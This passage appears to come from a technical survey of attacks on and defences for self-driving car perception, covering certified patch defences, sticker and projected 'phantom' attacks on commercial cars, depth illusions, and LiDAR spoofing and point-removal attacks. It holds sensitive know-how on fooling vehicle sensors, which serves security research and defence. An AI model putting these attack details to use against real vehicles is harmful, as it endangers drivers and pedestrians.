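The defence needs a lot of computing time. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds to process one photograph, while a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds. A faster setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some frames of a video, or processing the masked copies in parallel on several processors.

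A defence that only has to raise an alarm needs just one round of masking. It warns if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image. If the classifier labels a clean photograph correctly under every mask, any patch that makes it mislabel the photograph must trigger a warning, because the mask that hides the patch restores the true label. Minority Reports, an early defence of this kind, certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet photographs in Xiang and colleagues' tests, but only about 60% when they set it to match PatchCleanser's accuracy on clean images. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to photographs that the classifier mislabels under some masks, provided its confidence in those wrong labels is low. Its detector, HiCert, also warns when confidence under any mask is low. For a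 patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, HiCert's certified accuracy came within 0.1 percentage points of its clean accuracy, compared with a gap of 9.1 for the previous best method. But an attacker can still set off the alarm at will, and a driverless car then has no reliable label for the sign.

### Certified results since 2025

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figure, 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch. The table compares it with other methods that return a label. *PatchCURE* (2023) saves computing time by masking a network's intermediate features instead of the image, and its figures here come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The figures for MSGreedyCutout, another earlier method, come from *CertMask*.

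| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| MSGreedyCutout | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% |

CertMask's 75.5% is not yet a guarantee in the sense that PatchCleanser's 62.1% is, because its published proofs leave a gap. CertMask uses a single round of masks, arranged so that six of them hide any possible patch. If the answers for the masked copies disagree, it returns the class that appears exactly six times, or the majority answer if there is no such class. The proofs show that the masks cover every patch often enough, but not that this voting rule picks the right label. An attacker might design a patch that lets a seventh masked copy produce the right label. The right label would then appear seven times, and CertMask could return a wrong majority answer.

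The single round can also require a lot of computation. For a 32-pixel patch and the 48-pixel masks that Lyu and colleagues used, their formula gives 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser, with 36 masks, needs at most 1,296 runs of the classifier, and usually far fewer on clean images.

MRCert has the lowest certified accuracy in the table because it addresses a harder problem. PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean photograph with a known label, but a car has only an image that may already contain a patch. The car could check whether the classifier's answer stays the same under every pair of masks, but this check always fails on a successfully attacked image, because the mask that hides the patch changes the answer. MRCert instead searches for one mask under which the label stays the same whichever three further masks it adds. If it finds one, the label must be the one the classifier would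 give without the patch, assuming that the image contains at most one patch of the stated size.

Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert with patches 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the ImageNet photographs on which the attack had fooled the unprotected classifier, and for 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE certified none in either case. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds each. A certified label can still be wrong, because the classifier may also misread the unpatched sign.

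Other work extends the guarantees to new tasks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers images with several labelled objects, and *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) guarantees that the true label stays among a classifier's top few predictions. *CertVLA* (2026) applies double masking to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It accepts a movement computed under one mask only if the movement stays consistent whichever second mask is added. A robot can have a certificate for a whole episode and still fail at its task, so *CertVLA* reports certification and task success separately.

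Object detection is harder to certify than classification because the system must also find each object. *DetectorGuard* (2021) offered an early proof against patches that hide objects. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) improved certified results by about 10 to 40 percentage points and lost only about one point of performance on clean images. Its masks don't require knowledge of the patch's size or shape. Certified detection seems to have progressed little since then. Both defences address patches that hide objects, not patches that make a detector report an object that isn't there.

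### What the guarantee assumes

PatchCleanser's main results assume one square patch, no larger than the defender's estimate. Overestimating the size barely changes clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy gradually, but underestimating it removes the guarantee. This matters in a driving scene because a sticker's share of the frame roughly quadruples each time the car halves its distance, so a sticker that covers 2% of the frame at 20 metres covers about 8% at 10.

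The shape and number of patches also affect certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues repeated the test on 500 ImageNet photographs, allowing the attacker any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, including strips across its whole width. Certified accuracy fell to 49.8%, from 68.2% for a square. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. To certify an image against two patches, the classifier must be right under every combination of four masks. Using four masks hides more of the photograph, and checking every combination requires many more runs.

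### Patches on commercial cars

All these figures come from tests of known classifiers on single photographs. A commercial car runs an unknown model, which processes many images of the same sign as the car passes. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tested more broadly and found more mixed results.

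Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs. The researchers recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the detector. They prepared each attack on two publicly available detection models, without access to the cars' software. The five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, and they tested each three times on the roof of a car park.

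The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the stop sign on the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported against models the attacker had not seen. The attacks also ranked differently than in the laboratory. The one with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a published rate of 18.9% was among the two that worked.

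Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. A hiding attack on such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign, but a fake sign only has to succeed once. If an attack succeeds with probability $x$ at each of $m$ independent moments, the chances over the whole approach are

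$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - (1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the fake-sign attack succeeds 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to measurements on publicly available detectors the attacker had not seen. The three hiding attacks succeeded in 39% of frames on average, but in about 13% of whole approaches to the sign. For one published method with both kinds of attack, the estimates were 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for faking one.

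However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car that the stickers fooled had it, and the only car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign detection. The cars' detection models may differ too much from the public ones. The low test speed also favoured the cars. At 5 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with less than four at 30 miles an hour, so it had far more chances to detect the sign than it would on a road. For any one combination, three failures in a row are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 63%, but 84 failures across 28 combinations are much stronger evidence about the attacks as a group.

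A laboratory success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular sticker will hide a sign from a particular car. Most of these attacks failed, but one car was still vulnerable. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the cars, and their calculations suggest that fake signs work more easily on a car that remembers signs. Memory also affects how reliable a defence must be. To defeat a hiding attack, the defence has to work at only one of the moments when the car could store the sign, but to keep out a fake sign it has to work at all of them.

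## Projected images mistaken for real objects

The patches in the previous section make a network mislabel a sign, but a picture of a pedestrian can mislead a car even when the network labels it correctly. If someone projects the picture onto a road, a detector trained to recognize pedestrians will detect one, and the car may brake. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) called such images phantoms and tested them on two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS). Like a patch, a phantom is a presentation attack, so a check on the data's origin cannot detect it.

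### Tests on a Mobileye and a Tesla

The Mobileye 630 PRO is an add-on camera that warns the driver but does not control the car. For *MobilBye*, an earlier project, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) fitted one to a Renault and projected a speed limit sign from a drone. The device reported a limit of 90 km/h on a road where the limit was 30. It accepted signs in the wrong colours but none of the seven wrong shapes the team tried, such as a star and a triangle. It also ignored 15 of the 21 speed values that the team considered unrealistic, and for some of the others it reported a familiar limit, such as 60 for a sign that read 69. The team nevertheless concluded that signs with unrealistic speeds mislead the system.

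The second system, Tesla's Autopilot, can brake and steer. On a closed road, the researchers drove a Model X towards a projected pedestrian at 18 miles an hour, and the car slowed to 14. In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) used a television in the middle of a campus road to represent a digital billboard. It played an advertisement that included a stop sign for half a second, and the Tesla stopped. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* also describes projected lane markings that led the car towards the oncoming lane. The owner then braked and took control, according to *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article reposted by the university's security group, Cyber@BGU.

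An image shown for only 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye, according to Cyber@BGU's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a Wired article that the same group reposted. The effect may outlast the image in cars that remember signs, as most of those that Wang and colleagues tested do.

Tesla declined to comment on the early tests because the researchers had switched on experimental stop-sign software. The researchers told Threatpost that the software had not affected how the car reacted to the projected pedestrian and lane markings. Tesla later wrote to them that Autopilot is for attentive drivers who are ready to take over. The researchers replied that many drivers do not use it that way.

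### A correct label for a picture

Making a pixel-level adversarial example usually requires access to the model, a similar model or a long series of queries. Projecting a phantom requires none of these, because the attack relies on the detector working as designed. When the projected image shows a pedestrian, the label "pedestrian" and a high confidence score can both be correct for the pixels. The system makes a mistake if it concludes from the image that a person is standing in the road. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which includes a test design with projected lane lines, draws the same distinction between phantoms and attacks such as PGD.

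Most of the defences described so far therefore do little against phantoms. A phantom need not contain the traces of optimisation that many detectors look for. Training a classifier to keep its label despite small changes doesn't help when the label is already right. Certified patch defences have a more basic problem. If a defence guaranteed that nothing an attacker put in a small area of the image could make the system report a new pedestrian, the guarantee would also cover the exact pixels that a real pedestrian there would produce, and the system would miss that pedestrian.

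*Signs from above*, published by Ars Technica, reports that Mobileye's executives said the drone test revealed no vulnerability, because the system had seen an image of a street sign and accepted it. They also did not count the test as spoofing, a term they reserved for inputs that a human would not be expected to recognise as an attack. This is a reasonable defence of the classifier, which labelled the image correctly, but the driver needs to know the speed limit on the road, and the device reported the wrong one.

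### Why the other sensors did not overrule the camera

The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should not have detected a person where there was only light on the road. Nassi and colleagues report that the car treated the phantom as real despite this disagreement between sensors. On their project page, they suggest that Tesla had chosen a "better safe than sorry" policy.

A simple calculation shows why a manufacturer might choose one. Let $p$ be the probability that the obstacle is real, $C_h$ the cost of hitting it and $C_b$ the cost of braking for nothing. Braking has the lower expected cost when

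$$p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_h}$$

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever $p$ exceeds about 0.1%. The radar's failure to detect anything would have to be very strong evidence to bring $p$ below that, but it is often weak evidence, because the radars in common driver-assistance systems are less sensitive to stationary objects, according to an expert cited in *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China’s Li Auto Says* (Wu, 2024). Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, told Wired that a car that ignored every obstacle its other sensors had not confirmed would probably have some accidents.

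Charlie Miller, then the lead vehicle security architect at the driverless-car company Cruise, objected in the same Cyber@BGU repost that these attacks would have failed on most truly autonomous cars. Those cars carry LiDAR, which measures distance regardless of what a billboard displays. The researchers had not tested such cars. Miller's argument is convincing for a projected pedestrian, because LiDAR would detect only flat road, but less convincing for a stop sign, because a real one is also flat.

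### GhostBusters

Nassi and colleagues designed a countermeasure, GhostBusters, that uses only the camera. After an ordinary detector has found a road sign, four small networks each examine a different version of the image:

- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there. A sign in the middle of the road or in the sky is suspicious.
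- The surface network receives the sign alone, in full colour. Bricks or leaves showing through suggest a projection.
- The light network receives only the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign usually emits more light than a painted one reflects.
- The depth network receives the optical flow, which is the displacement of each part of the image from one frame to the next.

Optical flow contains information about depth because nearby things spread out faster as the car approaches. If a point appears at distance $x$ from the spot in the image towards which the car is moving, and lies at depth $Z$, a car moving at speed $v$ sees it move outwards at

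$$\dot{x} = \frac{x\,v}{Z}$$

When the camera moves forward at 10 metres per second, every part of a person standing 20 metres ahead moves outwards in the image by 50% of its $x$ per second. If a picture of a person lies on the road and stretches from 20 to 40 metres ahead, the near end moves outwards by 50% per second and the far end by only 25%. An upright board with the same picture would pass this test because all of it is at the same depth.

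A fifth network, the combiner, makes the final decision using activations from an inner layer of each of the other four, which contain more detail than their final outputs. The researchers trained the system on 20,432 images of projected signs and of real signs filmed on city streets at night. For the context network, they used another 20,658 images of roads with the centre blanked out. The phantoms included 40 kinds of sign on nine surfaces, according to the related patent application, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023).

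On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters had an AUC above 0.99 and detected 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs. It reduced the average success rate of phantoms against seven sign detectors from about 90% to below 1%, and took 1.2 milliseconds per sign. The table gives detection rates from the patent application for several combinations of networks, each with its threshold set so that it rejected no real signs in the test.

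| Networks used | Phantoms detected |
|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |

The depth network contributes most to the full system. Removing it lowers the detection rate to 66.7%, while removing any other network lowers it by less than one percentage point. The surface network alone detects 79.6% of phantoms, but the surface and light networks together detect none. This can happen because the threshold is set to allow no false alarms, so it depends on the most suspicious real sign in the test, and one unusual sign can ruin a combination's detection rate. The full system's advantage over a single network trained on the same task is uncertain, because the researchers have published two figures for the single network,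 90.6% and 97.6%.

A false alarm is more serious here than for most detectors, because it could make the car ignore a real stop sign. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about six in 10,000. The actual uncertainty is larger, because many of the images showed phantoms and the researchers set the threshold on the same images. All the phantoms were projected road signs, so the test did not cover projected pedestrians or signs on a screen, although both had made the Tesla brake.

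The researchers also attacked GhostBusters with eight white-box methods. Under these attacks, its accuracy was on average more than 50 percentage points higher than that of any of the four networks alone. They argue that the physical setting limits an attacker, who controls the projected picture but not the wall behind it or the way the picture moves as the car approaches. A picture on a smooth wall might pass the surface network's check, but few smooth walls are plausible places for a road sign. This argument is better than those for most of the detectors in the section on pixel changes. But the comparison with single networks does not measure how often a phantom optimised against all four would succeed on a real road.

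### Depth checks and attacks on them

Later work has concentrated on depth, which most clearly distinguishes a person from a picture of one. Software can estimate depth from a single image using cues such as perspective and familiar sizes, but a good picture contains the same cues. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) introduced 26 test scenes with flat patterns that look like holes in a wall or floor, and these easily fooled single-image methods.

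A pair of cameras provides geometric evidence. A point at depth $Z$ appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, called the disparity, is

$$D = \frac{B\,F}{Z}$$

where $B$ is the distance between the cameras and $F$ is the focal length in pixels. With cameras 0.3 metres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the disparity is 15 pixels at 20 metres and 7.5 at 40. A wall 20 metres away has a disparity of 15 pixels even if someone has painted a distant road on it.

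This works only if the software matches the right points in the two images. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 3,000 scenes containing pictures, screen replays, holograms, mirrors and other illusions. Pictures and screens caused errors in methods that estimate depth from a single image, while glass and mirrors caused errors in matching between two cameras. Their system combines both estimates, using a vision-language model to help assess which is more reliable in each part of the image. For example, it relies less on the two-camera estimate where it recognises a mirror.

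An attacker can also target the depth estimate. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which printed patches on a vehicle caused average errors of more than 6 metres in single-image depth, and textures covering the whole vehicle caused errors of more than 10 metres. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025), projected light made parts of objects disappear from the estimate, although people could easily see the light. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) extends such attacks to pairs of cameras, with a texture that makes a car blend into the background. The physical evidence comes from a 3D-printed car at 1:30 scale, so it is uncertain how well the attack would work on a road. If a car defends against phantoms by ignoring everything that seems to have no depth of its own,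 an attacker who can falsify the depth estimate can make it ignore a real vehicle.

New ways of producing phantoms have appeared. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) used anamorphic drawings, which are flat but look like solid objects from one viewpoint. In a driving simulator, the drawings fooled four detectors more than 90% of the time in good conditions and 60 to 80% of the time in poor ones. The viewpoint changes as a car moves, which should help a motion check detect such a drawing. *Ghost Attack* (2026) applies the phantom idea to face recognition, using an image formed in free space.

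There is less evidence about newer production cars. In 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y at a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The car hit the wall at 40 miles an hour, while a Lexus with LiDAR stopped, according to 98.7 The River's *Self-Driving Tesla Crashes Into Wall Painted to Look Like a Road* (2025). One filmed run doesn't establish a failure rate, but the result fits the laboratory findings on estimating depth from a single image.

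### Advertisements and real signs

Cars also encounter many pictures that nobody intended as attacks. In 2024 a Li Auto L9 Pro braked abruptly on a Chinese highway, and the car behind ran into it. Li Auto said the system had mistaken a truck pictured on a billboard for a real one. A year earlier, another of its models had braked for a picture of a runner. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* reports that the company promised to improve the software. The article lists LiDAR among the sensors that failed to prevent the error but adds that cheaper versions of the L9 lack it, so it is unclear whether this car had LiDAR.

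Such pictures make it risky to assume that "phantom" means "nothing there". If a bus carries an advertisement with a life-size person on the back, a car should reject the person but still brake for the bus. In Rober's test, too, the picture of a road was on a real wall. A system therefore needs to estimate both what the picture shows and what surface it is on. Depth sensors help mainly with identifying the surface.

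Road signs are harder to verify because a real sign is also a picture on a flat surface. An accurate copy on a roadside board could have the right depth, surface and brightness, and might stand in a plausible place. The only difference from a real sign would be that the road authority did not put it there. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a similar attack, in which printed advertisements contain hidden road signs that a car would detect but a driver would not notice.

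Checking a sign's origin can help establish whether it is genuine when the image alone cannot. In *MobilBye*, Nassi and colleagues proposed that each sign carry a printed code containing its type, its location and a digital signature. A car could verify the signature and compare the location with its own position, so a code copied to another place would fail the check. They acknowledge that an attacker could get around the location check by falsifying the car's satellite position. The car would also need a policy for old signs without codes, since ignoring them all would be dangerous. The method cannot extend to pedestrians, who carry no signature, so for them the car still has to rely on physical evidence such as depth and motion.

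## False points in LiDAR data

A LiDAR would usually expose the projected pedestrian in the previous section as fake. But its measurements depend on incoming light, which an attacker can also send. Researchers have used false laser pulses to add obstacles to a point cloud and to remove real cars and people from it.

### How a pulse becomes a distance

A LiDAR calculates distance from the time $t$ between firing a pulse and receiving its echo:

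$$d = \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second. If a false pulse arrives 20 billionths of a second before the real echo and the sensor accepts it, the point appears three metres too close.

After each pulse, the receiver detects incoming light for a short time. In cars it commonly records only the strongest return, as Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues explain in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (2025). A simple receiver will therefore record any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength as an echo of its own. The attacker can falsify the distance but not the direction, because the sensor places every return along the line of the pulse it just fired. Each false point also replaces a real one, since the sensor keeps only one return per pulse.

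An attacker can add points to make a detector report an obstacle on an empty road. A removal attack displaces the points on a real object, either scattering them at random distances or moving them so close to the sensor that it discards them as errors. A false obstacle can make a car brake hard even if it appears in only a few sweeps, but a removal attack has to succeed in sweep after sweep. Wang and colleagues calculated a similar asymmetry for road signs.

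### From 60 false points to 6,000

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried to fool the detector in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. They used a Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating 16-beam sensor. The detector reported no obstacle when they replayed false points recorded indoors, so they used a computer to search for arrangements of up to 60 points that would fool it. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reports that the resulting false obstacle appeared 2 to 8 metres ahead of the car, and *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) gives a success rate of 75%. That rate applies to modelled points in the detector's input, not to a physical attack on a car.

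Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used the same sensor and up to 200 points to create a false vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead. A real car at that distance returns about 2,000 points, but detectors accept far fewer because they also have to recognise distant and partly hidden cars. Sun and colleagues based a defence on the fact that a nearby car with only 200 points and nothing in front of it is physically implausible.

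Three years later, attackers could produce many more points. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) studied nine LiDAR models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. At distances of up to 10 metres, they added more than 6,000 points to the VLP-16's data, across more than 80 degrees of its field of view, which was enough to form the full shape of a car or a person. Individual points were typically about 10 centimetres out of place, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres between sweeps. An attacker who can do this no longer needs a weakness in the detector, because the false car can have as many points as a real one.

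But of the seven sensors in these tests, only the VLP-16 let the attacker choose a shape. Another older Velodyne model fires two beams at once, so its false points came in pairs at the same distance. The five newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses or mark them, so the researchers could not place points precisely. Most earlier research had assumed that an attacker could draw any shape, and had tested this only on the VLP-16 or not at all.

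An attacker can remove real points without placing false ones precisely. Sato and colleagues flooded the sensor with false pulses, which scattered the real points in the affected region at random distances. In an outdoor test with real vehicles, Apollo's model stopped detecting five cars for more than 10 seconds. The attack also worked on most of the newer sensors, although varied timing had defeated an earlier, more precise removal attack.

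### Tests on moving cars

Earlier physical experiments had been limited to distances of 15 metres and target speeds of 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), raised these limits to 110 metres and 60 km/h. On a closed road, a human driver approached a pedestrian standing beside the lane while a roadside device aimed false pulses at the LiDAR on the car's roof. The team drove the route four times at each of six speeds and ran object detectors on the point clouds.

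The table gives the results at 60 km/h for the Livox Horizon sensor, which varies its timing, and the Hesai AT128, which marks its pulses. The attack on the AT128 was a stronger version designed to get past the marking. The table also shows how often each detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: detected without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: detected without attack |
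|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

In the Horizon results, the detector always found the pedestrian between 20 and 30 metres without the attack and almost never with it. Sato and colleagues take 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time, so a car at that speed could not stop in time if it first detected the pedestrian 20 metres away. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds.

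The AT128 results are convincing only at longer distances. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so a 50% success rate at that distance is not evidence that the attack had any effect. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rates at short range mainly to sweeps in which their device did not detect the LiDAR's light.

In a separate test at 60 km/h, the team created a false wall in front of a car carrying a Velodyne VLP-32c, the older model that fires two beams at once. The wall averaged about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres away, but about 250 at 50 to 60 metres. The test counted false points and did not show how a self-driving car would react.

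The researchers used a small test vehicle with the same Velodyne model, controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. When the attack removed the car's points from the LiDAR data, the vehicle drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist. The researchers give no success rates for these tests. They limited the speed to protect their equipment and because the test road was short. No published test in this series involved a commercial robotaxi, which may have its own defences.

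### Gaps and shadows behind an object

A solid object blocks light, so if a detector reports a car 6 metres ahead, the car should stop nearly all the LiDAR beams that reach it. When the "car" consists of 60 false points, most beams pass through the space it should fill and return from the road or buildings behind. CARLO, a defence by Sun and colleagues, looks for such beams and for empty space inside the reported box, and rejects objects that are too transparent.

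Sun and colleagues reported that CARLO wrongly rejected about 0.5% of genuine objects, none of which were vehicles close ahead. They also trained a detector, SVF, to use the same physical information. It resisted attacks better than CARLO but was slightly less accurate on ordinary data. They warned that both defences might fail against attackers with better equipment.

*Shadow-Catcher* is a related check on the region behind an object, where the LiDAR should record no points. If the sensor is at height $H$, and an object of height $h$ stands at distance $d$, the shadow on level ground ends at

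$$d_{\text{end}} = \frac{H\,d}{H-h}$$

If a LiDAR sensor is 2 metres above the ground, a car 1.5 metres tall and 10 metres away casts a shadow that reaches 40 metres from the sensor. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) describes a system that traces this region for every detected object and examines the points inside it. If the shadow looks wrong, a second model estimates whether the object is false or whether an attacker has put points into the shadow of a real object. Without this second step, an attacker could use the check to make a car ignore a real obstacle.

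*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) applies the idea in reverse, using shadows that don't match any detected object to find obstacles that an attacker has hidden from the detector. This works only if the attack leaves the shadow intact, and a flood of false pulses may also fill the shadow with random points.

A dense false object is harder to expose by checking its shadow. Each false point replaces a real return from the road behind it, so a car made of thousands of false points can cast a realistic shadow. Sato and colleagues conclude that defences may fail, at least on sensors like the VLP-16, if they rely on attackers being unable to produce realistic shapes.

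### Whether points persist between sweeps

Real objects usually move smoothly from one sweep to the next, while false ones may appear suddenly or jump around. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) checks for this difference in the points themselves, before any detector draws boxes around objects. Boxes often fit small or distant objects badly, which makes checks that depend on them unreliable.

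ADoPT first estimates how every point has moved between two sweeps, $F_1$ and $F_2$, by minimising

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{chamfer}}(F_1,F_2) + \beta\,L_{\text{coherence}}(F_1)$$

The first term is small when the moved points of $F_1$ land close to points in $F_2$. The second is small when neighbouring points move together, as points on one solid object should. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two. ADoPT uses these movements to shift the points from several past sweeps to where they should be now, then merges them with the new sweep. It groups nearby points into clusters and discards every cluster that contains any past points. The remaining clusters contain only new points, which suggests that they are false objects.

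Cho and colleagues tested this on nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with a 32-beam LiDAR. They generated the false points by computer rather than with a laser. Dense attacks added up to 200 points in the shape of a car, cyclist or pedestrian, and sparse attacks added up to 64 points for a car. The paper's supplement, in Cho's *Towards Attack-Resilient and Robust Perception Systems*, reports a detection rate of 95.2% for dense false pedestrians, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. For sparse false cars, the detection rate was 85.4% and the false-alarm rate was 9.3%.

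Two earlier methods did worse than ADoPT on the same false pedestrians. 3D-TC2 compares the predicted movement of objects with the boxes a detector draws. With a common detector, it caught 56.9% of the dense false pedestrians at a false-alarm rate of 20.7%. On dense false cars, it caught 98.6%, slightly more than ADoPT's 97.2%, so ADoPT's advantage is mainly on small objects. CARLO flagged 48.0% of the attacked sweeps with false pedestrians and 47.2% of the honest ones, which is little better than guessing. Sun and colleagues designed CARLO for a sparse attack, but even on that it caught only 54.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 47.9%. These results are far worse than the ones they reported, perhaps because of the different sensor data and badly fitting boxes.

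ADoPT's two main results also depend on different settings, because Cho chose the minimum number of points in a cluster and the maximum distance between them separately for each attack. On the road, nobody knows in advance which attack to expect. A car that ran both versions would flag between 9.3% and 13.8% of attack-free sweeps, depending on how often the false alarms coincided. At ten sweeps a second, even 9.3% means about 56 false alarms a minute.

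ADoPT most often fails when false points lie near a real object. In Cho's example, the detector treated a false car and the real one next to it as a single vehicle, and ADoPT raised no alarm because the combined cluster contained past points. Cho argues that such failures hardly matter because the self-driving car must avoid the real object anyway. That is true if the object is already in the car's path, but false points beside a parked vehicle could make it seem to block the lane.

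An object's sudden appearance is also ambiguous evidence of an attack. A child who steps out from behind a van is absent from earlier sweeps too, and a car that waited for more sweeps before treating the child as real would lose time to brake. A false wall that stays in one place will eventually have appeared in many sweeps, as a real wall would. An alarm therefore has to come early, when the system has the least information to distinguish an attack from a real emergency.

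### Recognising the sensor's own pulses

Many newer LiDARs vary when they fire. An attacker who cannot predict the firing time cannot choose the delay of a false pulse, so the false point appears at an unpredictable distance. Sato and colleagues measured this variation in five sensors and converted it into distance. The standard deviation was 1.5 metres for the Robosense Helios, 26 metres for the Livox Horizon and 110 metres for the Leddar Pixell.

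Varied timing disrupts the shape the attacker is trying to create, but the sensor still accepts the false pulse. A recognisable pulse also lets the sensor test whether a return is its own. The Hesai XT32 appears to fire two pulses for each measurement, with a varying gap between them, and to accept a return only if it has the same gap. This is a physical form of source checking, because the gap ties a return to a pulse the sensor sent, much as a digital signature ties a file to a device.

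In direct tests, the original flooding attack could add or remove only 113 points on the XT32 but removed more than 5,300 on the VLP-16. To estimate how such differences would affect a detector, Sato and colleagues simulated a false car at 15 distances, up to 14 metres ahead, in a scene based on recorded driving data. They applied the errors they had measured on each sensor.

Varied timing often helped a great deal, but how much depended on the detector's training data. The table shows how often PointPillars, a widely used detector, accepted the false car after training on five collections. The last column averages the results for the five sensors with varied timing.

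| Training data | Predictable timing | Varied timing |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes could detect a car from as few as 10 points, which helps with distant cars but also makes false ones easier to create. The test may exaggerate the problem because it counted any detection that overlapped the false car's position, even slightly, as a success.

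The benefits of pulse recognition were almost the opposite. When the simulated sensor accepted only 100 points of the false car, success at adding the car fell by just 3% on average. But success at hiding a real car fell by 63%, because losing about 100 points leaves most of the car visible. The sensor filters out returns that fail the check, but it gives the few false points that pass the same weight as real ones.

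Two years later, the same group also weakened the case for pulse recognition as a defence against removal attacks. In laboratory tests, the stronger attack by Sato and colleagues removed 96% of the points in the targeted part of the XT32's view, and all of them for the AT128. Outdoors, with the XT32 stationary, it hid a real car 12 metres away for 15 seconds with 98% success. The attack sends so many pulses that some match the expected gap by chance. It is more demanding than the original flooding attack because its device must also follow the sensor's rotation. The original attack was enough against a third sensor, the Livox Mid-360.

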